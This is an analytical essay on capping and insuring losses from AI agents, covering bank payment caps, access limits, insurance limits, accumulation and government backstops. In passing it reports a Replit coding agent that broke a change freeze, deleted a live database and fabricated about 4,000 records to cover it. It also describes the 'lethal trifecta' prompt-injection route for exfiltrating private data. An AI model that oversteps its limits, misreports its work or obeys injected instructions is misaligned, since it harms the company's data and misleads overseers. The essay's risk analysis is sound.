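Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The account holds $2 million, and the bank rejects any transfer that would take the agent's total for the day above $10,000. The cap cuts the largest direct loss in a day from $2 million to $10,000. By the formula 3B/n, the company needs 3,000 loss-free days to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent loses at most $10 a day on average. Without the cap, it would need 600,000 days, or more than 1,600 years. If the company ran 100 such agents and their errors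 were independent, it could collect the 3,000 days in a month.

But the bank counts only money that leaves the account:

| What goes wrong | Largest loss with the cap in place |
|---|---|
| The agent pays forged invoices | $10,000 a day until someone notices |
| It signs a contract for goods to be delivered next year | The value of the contract |
| It forgets a $500 premium and the company's fire insurance lapses | The cost of a fire |
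| It emails the customer file to a stranger | No limit from the cap |
| It tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas | No limit from the cap |
| Copies at 50,000 companies accept the same forged invoices on one day | $500 million |

If an accountant checks the payments once a month, forged invoices can cost about $310,000 before anyone stops them, so B for an incident depends on the speed of detection as well as on the cap. With the 50,000 copies, each company's loss stays within its own limit, but the companies use different banks, so no single bank can see or stop the total.

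The bank also has to enforce the cap itself, because a model might not follow an instruction to stay within it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, mentions a Replit coding agent that had been told to freeze all changes. It deleted a live database and made up about 4,000 records to cover the deletion.

Even a control outside the model has to be very reliable. If the bank's check fails on one day in 10,000 and the agent empties the account on that day, the failures add $200 a day to the average loss, 20 times the tolerance of $10.

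### Limits on access, and approval by people

Restricted permissions can limit some harms that a payment cap does not. For example, an agent that can open only the customer record it is working on can leak one record at a time rather than the whole customer file.

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a combination of three permissions: access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and an agent with all three permissions may follow them and send the private data to the attacker. The payment agent has all three if it reads customer records, receives invoices and writes emails. Removing any one of them blocks this route but makes the agent less useful. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats from AI with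 26 insurance products and exclusions, and puts the trifecta among the risks that need technical controls before insurers can sensibly cover them.

Human approval works differently, because it makes bad actions rarer but not smaller. If reviewers catch 95% of bad payments, the average loss falls twentyfold, but the largest possible loss is still the largest payment a reviewer might approve by mistake. Approval is most useful for actions that nobody can undo. A company can hold transfers for a day so that mistakes can be reversed, and focus its reviewers on the actions that still can't be.

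People cannot approve every piece of advice an AI gives. At the ten billion prompts a day used earlier for illustration, reviewing each answer for one minute would take about 21 million people working eight-hour days. A developer also cannot cap what a reader does with an answer. Google's AI search feature, which had no power to spend money, made false claims about the solar company Wolf River Electric. The company sued Google, and Trout and colleagues report that the claims cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

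### Why insurers want a largest loss

Insurers have long faced losses they cannot bound by design. In 1982 the actuary Baruch Berliner listed criteria for whether a risk is insurable, including the maximum possible loss. According to Leung and colleagues, his other criteria included randomness, the average loss per event and the limits of the cover.

Insurers usually meet the criterion by writing a limit into the contract. A policy with a limit of $10 million pays at most that much, whatever the damage, so an insurer can price even a risk whose average loss is infinite. Suppose each incident costs at least $1 million and losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1. With a limit of $10 million, the insurer pays $3.3 million per incident on average. The average payment rises to $5.6 million with a limit of $100 million and to $7.9 million with a limit of $1 billion. The average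 loss to the victims is infinite in all three cases.

An insurance policy's limit is a valid bound B on what the insurer pays. A regulator who used it in Hoeffding's inequality would get a valid guarantee about the insurer's payments, but not about harm. Contracts between companies have the same limitation. Many software suppliers cap their liability at a year's fees. If a customer who pays $50,000 a year loses $5 million through a supplier's error, the cap shifts $4.95 million of the loss from the supplier to the customer. It generally doesn't limit claims by strangers injured by the error, because they never signed the contract.

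### Many claims from one cause

A limit on each policy doesn't stop thousands of policies from paying out together. Insurers call this danger *accumulation*. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives a small example in which a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line passes a whole defective batch, and one error becomes thousands of identical claims.

An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit and a 1% chance per year of a full claim, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance that they exceed $150 million in a year is less than one in 100,000. The risk is different if 80% of the customers are split equally among three AI providers and those customers' claims come only from provider failures. If each provider has a 1% chance of failing per year, and a failure hits all of its customers, the expected cost is still $100 million. But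 in about 3% of years the insurer owes at least $2.7 billion, and it will go bankrupt in such a year unless it holds enough capital to cover the claims.

The 80% figure is close to reality, since Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of the large models that AI agents run on. They also argue that diversification fails when the distribution of losses has a heavy enough tail, because a single loss can exceed everything else the insurer covers, and each new policy then adds more catastrophic risk than its premium covers. Policy limits partly solve this by capping each claim, so spreading risk over many customers works again if losses are independent. But limits can't make losses independent, so customers' reliance on the same few providers remains the harder problem.

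### Are single incidents getting worse?

Trout and colleagues think incidents are becoming less frequent per use but more severe. From 2023 to 2025, their index of incidents roughly doubled each year while their index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions.

They rely mostly on individual cases as evidence of severity. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 the Wolf River suit had been filed, and a growing number of families were suing over deaths, in cases that could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also point to Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system when safeguards are off.

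This is weaker evidence for a heavier tail than it looks. The number of incidents roughly quadrupled over the two years, and the largest loss in a bigger sample tends to be larger even if nothing else changes. With a tail index of 1, four times as many incidents make the typical largest loss four times as big. The amount a plaintiff claims may also be far from what a court awards. The argument from capability seems stronger to me, since agents with access to payments and production systems can do things that a chatbot in 2022 could not.

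Some authors' employers have a stake in the conclusion because they would gain from a large market for AI cover. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, and others work for insurers or for brokers such as Aon. Other authors come from universities, research institutes, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Actual claims are still small. *AI Risk*, a 2026 article by Allianz, one of the world's largest insurers, reports few clearly confirmed AI losses, though staff often suspect that AI contributed to a loss but cannot prove it. A company press release from November, published on LiveNews.co.nz as *Allianz* (2026), added that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. The cases Allianz is tracking could cost the whole industry around $100 million. They include accidents involving allegedly defective vehicle safety systems and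 shareholder suits over misleading statements about AI.

A few calm years would be normal under a heavy tail too, and Allianz itself expects a substantial increase.

### Exclusions, and a warning to shareholders

Some insurers are already moving to limit their exposure to AI losses. Most older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may cover losses that insurers did not price in. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" in this way. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American liability insurers, introduced optional clauses on generative AI. One of them, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons expects disputes over how broadly those words apply, and compares the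 change to the exclusions that insurers wrote about 20 years ago after discovering that ordinary policies covered hacking.

An exclusion reduces the insurer's B to zero for the excluded cause. The injured person can still sue the company that used the AI system, but the company then has to pay any damages itself.

AI developers face the same gap on a larger scale. Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. In it, the company warns that a single insurer, or even the entire industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company also says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in *Anthropic warns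 its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026).

Companies have a legal reason to list every serious danger in a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over omitted risks. The warning therefore does not estimate how likely such an incident is, and it gives no maximum loss. It does show that a leading developer does not assume its insurance would cover everything it might owe. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities. An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's losses, so a contract with an uncapped one sets no B for the company.

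### Legal caps and public money

Governments have dealt with uninsurable losses before. The United States has used two schemes, one for nuclear power since 1957 and one for terrorism since 2002, the year after the attacks of September 11 led insurers to withdraw:

| | Nuclear accidents (Price-Anderson Act) | Terrorism (Terrorism Risk Insurance Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Private insurance, $500 million per site | Each insurer, up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the lines covered |
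| Who pays next | The owners of all reactors, up to about $165 million per reactor | The government 80%, insurers 20% |
| Where the duty to pay ends | About $16 billion per accident | $100 billion a year |
| Beyond that | Congress decides | Nobody has to pay |

Neither ceiling limits how bad an accident or an attack can be. Trout and colleagues put American losses at about $150 billion from September 11 and about $20 trillion from COVID-19, in today's money. The nuclear pool would cover less than 0.1% of a loss as large as the pandemic's.

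Even where the law sets no cap on liability, bankruptcy limits what a company pays when its debts exceed what it owns. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but it required the owner of the Fukushima plant to hold only 120 billion yen in insurance or similar security. Compensation has passed 10 trillion yen, and the company could pay only because the state advanced the funds.

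Proposals for AI borrow from both schemes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop, modelled on Price-Anderson, for AI losses that are too large and too connected for private insurers to cover (*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Trout and colleagues think cover of several billion dollars per company is achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident data, agree on standards and contract wording, test systems before insuring them and monitor them afterwards. Under their proposal, ordinary policies would exclude failures of the model provider, because one such failure could lead to claims on many policies at once. Private insurers would offer limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. Losses above $50 billion would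 fall mainly on governments, with help from a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers and from catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a disaster happens.

Each of these arrangements determines who pays. If an AI-assisted attack kills 100,000 people, a backstop compensates their families faster and more fully than a bankrupt company would, but the number of deaths, which a guarantee about harm has to be based on, stays the same.

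Economic losses are a partial exception, because prompt payment can prevent further damage. After September 11, major construction projects stopped for lack of terrorism cover, and airlines could not fly until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in the same way. A backstop could reduce the wider economic cost, but not the direct damage.

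### Do caps make people more careful or less?

The best argument that caps reduce harm is that limiting insurers' losses makes them willing to enter the market, and having their own money at stake then gives them a reason to inspect customers and charge careless ones more. Some insurers have done this well. Insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards. In the United States, anaesthetists and their insurers pooled malpractice claims to find out what was killing patients, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues, who describe both cases, regard the claims project as a major cause of the fall, though monitoring equipment also improved in those decades.

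Insurers might also require technical limits as a condition of cover, such as the bank's daily cap or a "circuit breaker" that halts many agents at once. The contract would then create a real bound, B, on harm.

This may not carry over to the largest losses. An operation on one patient can kill only that patient, and claims come in every year, so doctors and insurers can see which practices work. Insurers have no claims to learn from when a catastrophe has never happened. Trout and colleagues want insurers to price coverage for AI systems partly from performance tests, but tests cannot measure the average harm from failures they never trigger. It is also unclear whether insurers currently examine AI risk closely. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of the underwriters in the Lloyd's market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another only one business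 in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

A cap can also remove the incentive to prevent losses above it. Suppose a developer's system has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a safety measure costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. The measure saves society $50 million a year on average, so it is worth buying. But if the law limits the developer's liability to $1 billion, the measure saves the developer only $500,000 a year, and a developer that considers only its own costs won't buy it. An insurer that pays at most $1 billion has the same weak incentive to require it. Inspection would still help if the faults that cause small losses also cause disasters, which is plausible for sloppy access controls but much less so for help with a pathogen.

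A legal cap on liability makes more difference to a wealthy developer than to a poor one. A start-up with $50 million loses no more in a $100 billion disaster than in a $50 million one, with or without a $1 billion cap. For a developer that could pay tens of billions, the same cap removes most of the financial reason for care.

However, the nuclear scheme gives reactor owners a reason to watch each other, because they all pay after an accident at any one reactor. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up an institute that inspects plants and shares incident data, with support from an industry mutual that gives discounts to well-run plants. Serious incidents have since become much rarer. An AI developers' mutual could copy this arrangement, although a handful of competing developers may be less willing to open their systems to each other than power companies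 that serve different regions.

The law professor Gabriel Weil, one of Trout's co-authors, has proposed that courts impose extra damages when a company causes a moderate accident that could easily have been an uninsurable one. The company would then pay for the risk it took while it still has the money. This would work only if smaller accidents happen first and courts can judge how close each one came to catastrophe.
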